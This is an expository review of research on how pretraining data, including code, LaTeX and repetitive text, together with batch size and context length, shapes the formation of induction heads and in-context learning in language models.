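# How the composition of pretraining data, including code, markup and repetitive text, shapes the internals of language models

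## Induction heads, in-context learning and the ways text can repeat

A language model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. That text includes web pages and books, and usually also scientific papers, program code and other material in fixed formats. The mixture affects what the model knows, and it may also affect how the model works internally. Researchers have found small mechanisms inside trained models that form at recognisable points in pretraining. The best studied of these, the induction head, copies patterns from earlier in the same text. Code, markup, tables and logs tend to repeat in ways that suit this kind of copying, and there is evidence that LaTeX and XML documents speed up the formation of induction heads. It is still unclear how much the kind of text determines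 when such mechanisms form, how strong they become and whether the model relies on them.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 nats, and it falls to zero as the probability rises to one.

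Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position in the text and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens to read from and what information to pass on. A head's attention weights over the current and earlier positions add up to 1. Most transformers also have MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. A circuit is a small set of these components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

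### The induction circuit

Suppose the LaTeX snippet `\begin{align} x \end{align}` splits into nine tokens. The model has read as far as the second opening brace, at position 7, and has to predict the token at position 8.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `\begin` | `{` | `align` | `}` | `x` | `\end` | `{` | `align` | `}` |
| Mark | none | `\begin` | `{` | `align` | `}` | `x` | `\end` | `{` | `align` |

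In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. Position 3 then carries its own token, `align`, together with the information that `{` came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at position 7 compares the current token, `{`, with the previous-token information stored at earlier positions. Position 3 matches, so the head attends there and copies its token, which raises the probability of `align` as the next token. Once `align` is in place at position 8, the head attends from there to position 4 in the same way and predicts the closing brace.

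The circuit needs two layers because a head scores an earlier position only by what that position's vector contains. Without the mark, nothing in the vector at position 3 would show that a brace came before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also saw signs of a second route in GPT-2. In that route, the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Neither route depends on which tokens are involved, so the rule works even on a variable name that never appeared in training.

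A LaTeX file has hundreds of opening braces with different things after them, so matching a single token would point to all of them. Some induction heads narrow the search by matching several recent tokens. But copying helps only when the text continues as it did before. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and by "Potter" the third time. Models predicted "Potter" less well after their induction heads formed. How often a token recurs (frequency) and how often the same token follows it as before (reliability) are therefore separate properties of a text, and both affect how useful an induction head is.

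### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads, researchers feed a model random tokens and then the same random tokens again. Random text rules out the possibility that the model simply remembers which words usually go together. The prefix-matching score is the head's average attention, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it as follows, where s is the length of the random sequence and A(m, n) is the attention that position m pays to position n:

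score = [A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + … + A(2s−1, s)] / (s−1)

Let the sequence be "lamp seven blue oak", so s is 4 and the second copy starts at position 5. The attention weights below are invented.

| Current position | Position that should get the attention | Induction head | Previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (lamp) | 2 (seven) | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 6 (seven) | 3 (blue) | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 7 (blue) | 4 (oak) | 0.75 | 0.03 |
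| Score | | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The average covers three positions because the second "oak" has no successor within the first copy. Other groups compute the score a little differently, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses 50 random tokens and counts all 50 positions of the second copy. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) repeats 50 tokens four times. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and a few scored as high as 0.98.

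A high prefix-matching score is good evidence of where a head attends, but weaker evidence of what it does with the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues require that an induction head also copy, meaning that its output makes the attended token more likely. One head they examined in a model with 13 billion parameters (individual weights) had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. This head took part in translating between English, French and German.

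### Two measures of in-context learning

In in-context learning, a model uses material in the prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. Researchers use the term for two quite different measurements.

The loss-based measure compares a model's loss early and late in a text. Olsson and colleagues took the average loss at the 500th token and subtracted the average loss at the 50th. Later authors usually reverse the sign so that a larger number means more improvement, and Yin and Steinhardt call the result the token-loss difference. If a model averages 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the token-loss difference is 0.4. The choice of 50 and 500 is arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues found that other positions give similar results.

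Few-shot accuracy measures whether a model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". That word does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot produce it by literal copying.

The token-loss difference reflects everything that makes late tokens easier to predict, and where a text repeats names, phrases or formatting, much of that is copying. A model could improve a lot on this measure without getting any better at the capital-cities task. This matters for claims about training data, because highly repetitive text might improve one measure but not the other.

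### The phase change and what it showed

In a March 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed that a copying circuit underlies in-context learning in general. They analysed 34 transformers, with one training run for each, ranging from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training (1 to 3 billion in the small models), the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose steeply while the token-loss difference went from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and the loss curve showed a visible bump. They called this stretch the phase change. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot build the circuit, never went through it. After the phase change, the token-loss difference stayed nearly constant and was about the same for a two-layer model as for the largest one.

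Olsson and colleagues usually trained their small models on data that included about 10% Python code, but they also trained some on internet books alone, and the phase change developed in the same way. Code and markup therefore do not seem to be necessary for induction heads to form. Any effect they have must be on when the heads form, how strong they become, or how much the finished model uses them.

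Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning (in the loss-based sense) in large models. How good the evidence is depends on the size of the model:

- The coincidence in time holds for models of every size above one layer, but it is only a correlation. The large models also had no more than 15 saved snapshots each, so two events could look simultaneous without being so.
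- An experiment with the architecture goes further. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the information at a position with that of the position before it, which does the previous-token head's work for free. One-layer models then went through the phase change, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual.
- Head ablation, which means switching a head off to see what the model loses, gave the clearest causal evidence. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs the ablations showed that the heads contribute, but were only suggestive about whether they contribute most of it. There were no ablations for the large models.

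The most serious alternative explanation, which Olsson and colleagues raise themselves, is that the phase change may be when a model first learns to chain heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that step, and the effects of the others would be wrongly attributed to them.

### Where the link stands now

According to later work, induction heads clearly matter for the token-loss difference, but few-shot accuracy in larger models seems to depend mainly on function-vector heads. The output of these heads contains a compact representation of the task shown in the examples.

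Early evidence strongly suggested that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova switched off the 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B with the highest prefix-matching scores. One of their tasks was to tell repeating letter sequences such as "Q A Q A" from random ones, with ten labelled examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing gives about 50%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. When they blocked only the high-scoring heads' attention to tokens that the induction pattern would select, accuracy still fell to 65.3%, so much of these heads' contribution seems to come from the pattern itself. They note that this kind of ablation cannot show whether other mechanisms also matter.

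Yin and Steinhardt then compared the two kinds of head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top heads of each kind barely overlap, but the scores correlate, and a strong function-vector head usually has a fairly high induction score. They therefore switched off induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell about as much as it did after switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads while sparing the induction heads lowered it substantially. On the token-loss difference, removing induction heads did more damage in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. These results conflict less with Crosbie and Shutova's than they appear to, because Crosbie and Shutova did not separate out heads that do both jobs, and the right answer in their tasks is a label already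 in the prompt, which a copying head can supply.

Induction heads might still matter as a stage of development. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores and lose them later in training, but never saw the reverse. They conjecture that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism. Şahin and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by training a one-billion-parameter model that got no training signal from tokens it could have predicted by copying. The abrupt phase change disappeared, but the model still developed function-vector heads. On 34 few-shot tasks whose answers can't be copied from the context, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for a normally trained model. This counts against the idea that models need the abrupt transition, although some weak prefix matching survived, so induction could still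 play a small role.

How much a model relies on these heads depends on its architecture as well as its data. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was a standard transformer, one grew deeper during training by duplicating its own layers, and one applied a block of layers twice. Switching off the top induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one, both in few-shot performance and in late-token loss. A comparison of training mixes therefore needs models with the same architecture.

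### Repetition within a context and across training

"Repetitive data" can mean data that repeats within a context or across training. Repetition within a context is a pattern that recurs inside one training sequence, such as a tag name in an XML file or "public static void" in a Java class. An induction head can use the pattern immediately because the earlier instance is still in the context. Repetition across training means that the model sees the same document many times, perhaps billions of tokens apart. The earlier copy is then no longer in the context and can affect predictions only through the weights. Heavy repetition of this kind can harm a model. Some data repeats in only one of these ways, such as a server log that the model sees once (within a context) or a short poem without a recurring phrase that it sees a hundred times (across training).

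Induction heads formed in the models of Olsson and colleagues even though those models never saw the same data twice, so repetition within a context is enough. In the general-purpose text that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of tokens completed a two-token pair that had already occurred in the same context. That count is generous, because it includes common pairs like "of the" and cases where the first token had also been followed by something else. Still, such repetition is common enough to explain why a copying circuit can visibly lower the overall loss curve.

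### The Pile and the Pythia models

The text in that experiment came from the Pile, a public dataset that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, assembled at the research group EleutherAI. It holds 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. A selection shows how mixed such a training set is:

| Source | Share of the mix | Times seen per pass | Mean document size |
|---|---|---|---|
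| Filtered web pages | 18.11% | 1 | 4.33 KiB |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 14.40% | 2 | 30.55 KiB |
| Books3 | 12.07% | 1.5 | 538.36 KiB |
| ArXiv papers, in LaTeX | 8.96% | 2 | 46.61 KiB |
| GitHub code | 7.59% | 1 | 5.25 KiB |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 5.13% | 2 | 2.16 KiB |
| English Wikipedia | 1.53% | 3 | 1.11 KiB |

LaTeX and code together make up about a sixth of the mix. The third column shows deliberate repetition across training. Gao and colleagues gave more weight to sources they considered better, so one pass over the Pile contains Wikipedia three times. Differences in length and repetition complicate any comparison between kinds of text. The average LaTeX paper is almost nine times as long as the average code file and appears twice as often in training, so a difference between the effects of LaTeX and code could come from length or repetition rather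 than format. Gao and colleagues also extracted the readable text from the HTML of web pages, so the largest source has far less markup than the web itself.

Most work on how training data shapes a model's internals requires knowing what data the model had been trained on by a given point, which commercial developers rarely disclose. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 16 models for this purpose, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile and one on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. The release includes 154 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) for every model and tools that rebuild each training batch exactly. The deduplicated copy is smaller, at 207 billion tokens, so the models trained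 on it go through it about one and a half times.

Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear in the deduplicated Pythia models at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens into training. This is close to the window that Olsson and colleagues reported and long before the second pass over the data begins. The public checkpoints are sparse around this point, jumping from step 512 to step 1,000 and then to step 2,000, so researchers have to train their own models to test whether some kind of text brings the phase change forward by a few hundred steps. The fixed data order makes models of different sizes comparable, but apart from deduplication the suite offers no second data mix. Testing the effect of less LaTeX or more code therefore also requires training new models.

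## Experiments with artificial data: which statistics produce which circuit

Kinds of natural text differ in many properties at once, so training on them rarely isolates the effect of one. With artificial data, researchers write the rule that generates every sequence, so they can vary one statistic while holding the others fixed. They can often also calculate the best achievable predictions and measure how close a model comes to them. These experiments are less realistic, since most of the models are tiny and learn a single task. The models usually train only on artificial sequences, though some researchers use formal languages as a first training stage before natural text.

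### Burstiness, rare items and Zipfian distributions

An influential early experiment, reported in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), used images instead of words. Each sequence contained eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image whose label the transformer had to predict. The images were handwritten characters from 1,623 classes, and in the basic setup each class kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore either remember the label (in-weights learning) or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label (in-context learning).

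Two tests distinguished learning from the context from recall of the training data. In the in-context test, the sequence contained four examples each of two characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so guessing gives 50%. This test measures a form of few-shot accuracy, but the model can succeed by copying because the right label is always in the prompt. In the in-weights test, the final character did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to label it from memory.

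The main variable was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters rather than evenly. In a bursty sequence, the final character's class appeared three times among the eight examples. A second class also appeared three times, so the model could not simply output the most common label. As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context accuracy rose and in-weights accuracy fell. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. It also grew stronger when the images within a class varied more, and when a class could have several labels but kept the same one throughout any given sequence.

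A local variable name in a program fits this description well. It is rare in the training data overall, clusters in one file, and means something else in the next. The results are therefore a reason to expect code to favour in-context learning, although Chan and colleagues tested only images.

In these experiments all classes were equally common overall, and no model was good at both kinds of learning. Word frequencies, however, roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the item at rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. When α = 0, all items are equally common. When α = 1, the most common item appears twice as often as the second and a hundred times as often as the hundredth. Chan and colleagues varied α using 12,800 classes, which they made by rotating and flipping the characters. At α = 0 the models learned only in context, and at high values of α they lost that ability.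 At α = 1 they remembered the ten most common classes and could still use the context for new ones. They did not memorise the rare classes at any value of α. Natural languages also have an exponent near 1, but Chan and colleagues treat the match as a coincidence and warn that the best value may change with the training setup.

Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for circuits. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced their results in a minimal attention-only network and found that in-context learning appears abruptly when an induction head forms, and that the head then competes with in-weights learning. That competition may explain why some of the models in the image experiments used the context at first and gradually stopped.

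These experiments differ greatly from language modeling. The image models were trained to predict only the final label, whereas a language model predicts every token, and words do not come with separate labels. The data alone were also not enough to produce in-context learning, since recurrent networks (an older design without attention) stayed at chance on the in-context test after training on the same sequences.

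### Trigger tokens: what the induction head responds to

The next design is closer to text. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, generated sequences in which some character pairs hold everywhere and others hold only within one sequence. They began with a table, π, of how often each of 65 characters follows each other one in a small Shakespeare dataset. For each sequence they took a few trigger characters and assigned each a random output character. They then generated 256 characters, one at a time, by this rule:

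- If the current character i is not a trigger, the next character is j with probability π(j | i).
- If i is a trigger, the next character is always its output.

Suppose "t" is a trigger whose output is "z" in one sequence and "k" in another. In the first sequence, "z" follows every "t". The model can only guess the output at the first "t", but from the second onwards it can get the right answer by copying what followed the earlier one. On these later occurrences, a two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they were chosen anew for each sequence. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

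The choice between fixed and random triggers changed the circuit as well as the accuracy. With fixed triggers, the second-layer head was active only for the characters that had served as triggers in training, so the model had stored a list of them in its weights. With random triggers, the head responded to any repeated character. Only the second head matches the usual description of an induction head, and the first should do badly on the prefix-matching test because that test uses random tokens. A corpus in which the same few tokens always introduce the repeated material could therefore teach a narrower copying rule than one in which anything may repeat.

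Models also took longer to learn the more general head. In-context learning was slower with random triggers, fewer triggers per sequence, or rare fixed triggers. Bietti and colleagues suggest that random triggers slow learning because the second layer has to store associations for many more characters. They also varied the outputs. Models trained on uniformly random outputs handled both usual and unusual ones, while models trained on outputs that were already likely in Shakespeare did worse on unusual ones.

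In all these runs the model learned the general Shakespeare pairs first and the induction head later. To see how the circuit was built, Bietti and colleagues froze parts of a simplified model for the first 300 training steps. The matrix that turns an attended character into a prediction had to be learned first, while attention was still spread almost evenly. The second layer's attention could then learn what to match, and the previous-token head tended to be learned last. This order may be specific to the simplified model, in which several other matrices stayed at random values throughout training. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same token, so the experiment does not show what happens when a token has the same successor only half the time.

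### Simple statistics can delay the circuit

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, removed the general pairs altogether by using Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Each training sequence came from a new chain with its own random table of probabilities, usually over two or three possible tokens. Memorizing one chain's table would not help the model predict sequences from other chains, so it had to estimate each table from the context.

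The best simple method is to count token pairs, or bigrams. If token i has N successors in the context, and c of them are j, the estimated probability that j follows i is (c + 1) / (N + k), where k is the number of possible tokens. In the sequence A B A A B A B A, the first four A's are followed by B three times and by A once, so B should come next with probability (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. A cruder method counts single tokens, or unigrams. It wrongly favours A here, because the sequence has five A's and three B's.

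The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from unigrams during a long plateau, and then switched rapidly to bigrams. By the end, they had formed a previous-token head and an induction head. Edelman and colleagues call the induction head "statistical" because it predicts tokens in proportion to how often they followed the current token earlier in the sequence, whereas a simple copying head would return a single token. Models trained on sequences in which each token depended on the previous two progressed from unigrams to bigrams to trigrams.

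To test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders learning bigrams, Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains changed so that unigram counts carried no information. These models learned the bigram method much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. So the unigram method probably delays the bigram method. The same could happen in text where word frequencies alone predict a good deal, but Edelman and colleagues leave natural language as an open question.

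With only two or three distinct tokens, these small chains repeat every token almost immediately, whereas most words in a natural-language document appear once or twice. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also assumes unlimited data and does not explore how well the models perform when the distribution of chains changes.

### Regular spacing invites a positional shortcut

A model can also solve a copying task without matching any tokens if the repeated material appears in predictable positions. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task in which a trigger and its output appear once, and then the trigger appears again. In each training sequence, ℓ irrelevant tokens came before the first trigger, and another ℓ came between its output and the second trigger. If ℓ is 3, the output is at position 5 and the second trigger at position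 9. If ℓ is 4, they are at positions 6 and 11. A model can form an induction head, or it can learn a positional rule, such as copying from position 5 when the second trigger is at position 9. Both methods are perfectly accurate in training, but the positional rule fails when the two gaps differ in length.

Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of gaps decides between them, for a one-layer model that receives the identity of the previous token as part of its input and takes one large training step on each weight matrix. Each gap length teaches its own positional association, with a strength proportional to q/ℓ, where q is the share of sequences with that gap. The induction rule is the same for every gap, so its strength adds up across all of them. The ratio of the strongest positional association to the induction rule is therefore

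R = (largest value of q/ℓ) / (sum of all values of q/ℓ)

When every sequence has a gap of 3, R is 1. When gaps of 3 to 8 are equally common, R falls to about 0.27. The model learns the induction rule and handles any gap if R is low enough, but fails on some sequences if R is too high. The threshold falls as the number of possible triggers rises, because each trigger gets only a share of the induction signal. Longer gaps also reduce R, though they require more computation. In experiments, a three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same but less sharp change from shortcut to induction.

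Server logs with lines of equal length, or tables with fixed columns, come closest to this regular spacing. Training only on such files might teach a model to look in a fixed place instead of matching tokens. This may not hold in practice, because real training data mix many spacings and the theory assumes that each position has its own fixed vector, whereas many current models encode the distance between tokens. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts would arise in those models.

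### Mixed sources make copying worthwhile

The results so far concern what a model learns from repeated tokens but do not fully explain why copying lowers the loss on ordinary text. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) attribute the benefit to the mixture of sources in the training data. In one experiment, half of the sequences mention only "Mr. Dursley" and the other half only "Mr. Wonka", with filler words between mentions. At the first "Mr.", the model can do no better than even odds, but once a name has appeared, it can predict every later one with near certainty. If all the sequences had been about Dursley, the model could have stored the name in its weights and copying would have added nothing.

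The general argument uses the loss-based measure of in-context learning. A model that minimises its loss has to match the true probabilities at every position, and if a source's statistics do not depend on position, uncertainty about the next token cannot grow as the context gets longer. How quickly it falls depends on the mixture of sources in the data. In another experiment, each sequence recorded the flips of one coin from a large collection of coins with different biases. In theory, the average loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats above its final value, so doubling the number of flips halves the excess. A collection of software projects is also a mixture, because each project has its own names and conventions.

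This explains why using context improves prediction, but not why a model would learn a general copying rule. With only two names, a model could learn "if Wonka has appeared, predict Wonka", which wouldn't help with a third name. Riechers and colleagues restrict their claims to data like those seen in training. Their loss curve showed the bump characteristic of the phase change, but so did a recurrent network's, which has no attention heads. A bump in the loss alone therefore doesn't show that induction heads have formed.

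### Longer contexts delay attention, and repetition speeds it up

An induction head needs sparse attention, meaning that it concentrates on very few of the available tokens. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out why this kind of attention tends to appear late and suddenly. In their simplest task, the model receives T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and must apply a fixed transformation to the last one. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token contributes only 1/T of what it reads. It begins to learn the transformation slowly, and until it has done so there is no signal to improve the attention. After that, better attention makes the transformation easier to learn, and the reverse, until the loss drops abruptly. If the relevant token appears B times in the context, the length of the initial plateau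 is proportional to

T√d / B

Simulations matched this formula closely. Longer contexts therefore delay the drop, and repetition within a context brings it forward.

The tokens in this task are independent of one another, unlike words in a text. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (2026) studies data whose tokens depend on one another. Zucchet and colleagues used a more language-like recall task, in which a two-layer transformer reads a series of key–value pairs and then has to give the value for one of the keys. Transformers typically solve it with an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs multiplied the time to learn the task by almost five, while doubling the vocabulary multiplied it by about 1.7. They suspect that the number of pairs matters so much because the previous-token head and the induction head must both learn where to attend, and each depends on the other.

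Repetition within a context made learning up to four times as fast, even though the tests contained no repetition. Using two of the keys more often than the rest across all the training sequences made it up to twice as fast. This is a loose form of repetition across training, since certain items recur but whole documents do not. Too much of either kind can hurt learning. When a key appears several times in a context, its value is often the most frequent one there, so a model can choose that value without matching anything. Chan and colleagues added their second repeated class to rule out the same shortcut.

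These findings are consistent with Kawata and colleagues' result that longer gaps favour the induction head, which concerns the mechanism a model learns rather than how long it takes to learn it. Together with the trigger experiments, the two results suggest that varied data tend to produce a more general mechanism but slow learning. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that developers may already be speeding up learning when they add code at certain points in training, because code has less varied syntax than other text. They did not train on code, however, and by their own formulas long files with many different names would slow learning.

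### Circuits that recall facts

The kind of data also affects circuits that use information stored in the weights instead of the context. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name, and the biographies used varied sentences to give six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. The tests described each person in wordings the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

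Earlier research had described how models recall such facts. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token, the MLPs look up information about that person, and a late attention layer picks out the attribute needed to complete the sentence. The models in this study first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then hit a long plateau before they began to learn about individuals, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

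To find out what happens during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposed them on a new model as it trained from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. This is good evidence that the plateau is the time the model needs to form the attention part of the circuit. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, probably because they directed attention to the type of attribute rather than the name.

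Making some people more common than others shortened the plateau. When a person's frequency followed a power law like the one in the image experiments, the best exponent was between 0.6 and 0.8. A stronger skew gave worse results, probably through overfitting. Once the circuit existed, equal frequencies were better because the rarest people lowered average performance. Training on a subset of the people first and on everyone afterwards therefore produced a final model that had learned more. No biography was ever repeated, so the benefit came from varied descriptions of the same people.

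Natural text trains many abilities at once, and a circuit that formed for one purpose might already be available for another. Zucchet and colleagues say only that they suspect similar plateaus occur in training on natural text. The preferred exponents also differ from the value of 1 in the image experiments, so there is no reason to expect one skew to be ideal for every circuit.

### Grammar: rules, shortcuts and chance

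Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied when a model learns a grammatical rule and when it learns a shortcut instead. In one task, the model had to turn a statement into a question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A linear shortcut moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data were consistent with both rules, so only new sentences could show which one the model had learned.

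Whether the models learned the correct rule depended on a different part of the training data, in which they only had to copy statements. When these statements included clauses that separate the subject from its verb, such as "who doesn't sing", most models learned the rule. Without such statements, all 50 models failed to learn it. One kind of text thus changed how the models handled another, an effect that researchers hope for or fear when they add code to a mostly prose corpus.

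The results also depended on how many different sentence structures Qin and colleagues counted among the statements to be copied. Models memorised particular structures when there were fewer than five, and reliably learned a general rule when there were at least 50. In between, accuracy on the new sentences swung up and down during training and differed from run to run. Mixing sentences that favour the correct rule with sentences that favour the shortcut had a similar effect. Many runs never settled, and those that did ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy. Accuracy on sentences like those in training was perfect throughout, so it could not be used to detect these differences.

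Qin and colleagues used a vocabulary of just 72 words and inferred the rules from the models' answers, without identifying the circuits behind them. The thresholds of five and 50 structures are unlikely to apply to real corpora. The variation between runs is harder to dismiss because it also appeared in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which trained 80 models per configuration on the same task, changing only the random seed. The models' scores again fell into two groups. If the same happens with natural text, researchers who compare two training mixes with one run each could mistake chance for an effect of the data.

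## Predicting induction heads from how often word pairs repeat

The artificial tasks don't show how much repetition ordinary text needs before a model forms induction heads. In *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models on web text, on sequences that imitate the word pairs of web text but repeat them at a chosen rate, and on fully artificial sequences. They later added more models and data in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

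### The same text with a different batch size

The project grew out of research on human reading. A language model's loss on a word, which reading researchers call surprisal, helps predict how long people take to read that word. As a model trains, these predictions improve for a while and then level off or get worse. Earlier researchers had put the turning point at about two billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the turning point follows the phase change instead. To test this, they trained small GPT-2-style models with several batch sizes (the number of sequences a model processes before each weight update).

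In a two-layer GPT-2 model with a batch size of 4, the phase change came at about 64 million tokens. In the Pythia models it came at one to two billion. The turning point moved with the phase change on three of the four sets of reading times. The training text could explain some of the difference in timing, since the GPT-2 models trained on web pages and the Pythia models on the Pile. But the phase change also moved among GPT-2 models that differed only in batch size, so comparing two training mixes can mislead if the runs use different batch sizes.

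Aoyama and Wilcox also trained models with a penalty on the attention pattern of an induction head. In these models, the highest prefix-matching score stayed close to zero throughout training, and the token-loss difference was smaller than in a normal model. This supports the link between induction heads and the loss-based measure of in-context learning. The penalty had mixed effects on how well the models matched reading times.

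### Repetition makes the heads form faster once they start

For the experiment on natural text, Aoyama and colleagues used a billion tokens from the English part of CC100, a collection of web pages. Most of their models had 50 million parameters and two layers, the minimum for the standard induction circuit, but they also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters. In the original version of the study, the models went through a sample of 100 million tokens ten times. In the revised version, they saw the full billion tokens once, so repeated passes over the data can't explain the results.

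Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight lines to each model's highest prefix-matching score over time: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The onset is the point where the first line meets the second, and the slope of the second line measures how fast the score rises. They changed one property of the training at a time:

| Change | Onset, counted in updates | Slope of the rise |
|---|---|---|
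| Larger batch (4 to 512 sequences) | Earlier | No clear change |
| Longer context (4 to 2,048 tokens) | Earlier | Steeper |
| More text with repeated word pairs | No clear change | Steeper |

Models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads. Over 95% of such short stretches of web text contain no repeated word pair, so the models had almost nothing to copy. Larger batches produced weaker heads by the end of training, perhaps because all the models saw the same number of tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates.

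A longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs in each sequence. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and varied only how often pairs repeated. Deleting or inserting words would have broken the grammar, so they cut the text into 64-token chunks and selected them by whether they contained a repeated pair. The share of chunks with a repeated pair ranged from 30% to 100%, and no induction heads formed at 30%. With larger shares, the score rose more steeply (a rank correlation of 0.93, p = 0.002) and ended higher.

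The correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64, which suggests that more repetition leads to an earlier onset, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Aoyama and colleagues conclude that repetition affects the slope and not the onset. However, with only seven settings, even a fairly large effect on the onset could miss significance. There is good evidence that repetition speeds up the rise, but too little data to rule out that it also makes the onset earlier.

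Selecting web chunks by whether they contain a repeated pair may also have changed other properties of the text. Chunks with a repeated pair probably include more lists, menus and passages about one named person than chunks without one.

### A formula for the onset

Batch size and context length predict the onset well enough for a simple formula. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each, the number of training tokens at onset is

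N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.5 but cuts the number of updates by about 23%, because each update covers twice as many tokens. Doubling the context length multiplies the tokens by 1.3 and cuts the updates by about 35%.

With a batch of 16 sequences and a context of 1,024, the formula puts the onset of induction heads at about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Three runs with different random seeds averaged about 3,200 updates. With a batch of 512 and the same context, the formula gives about 407 million tokens, or 780 updates, and the three runs averaged about 810. Changing the batch size alone therefore moved the onset by hundreds of millions of tokens.

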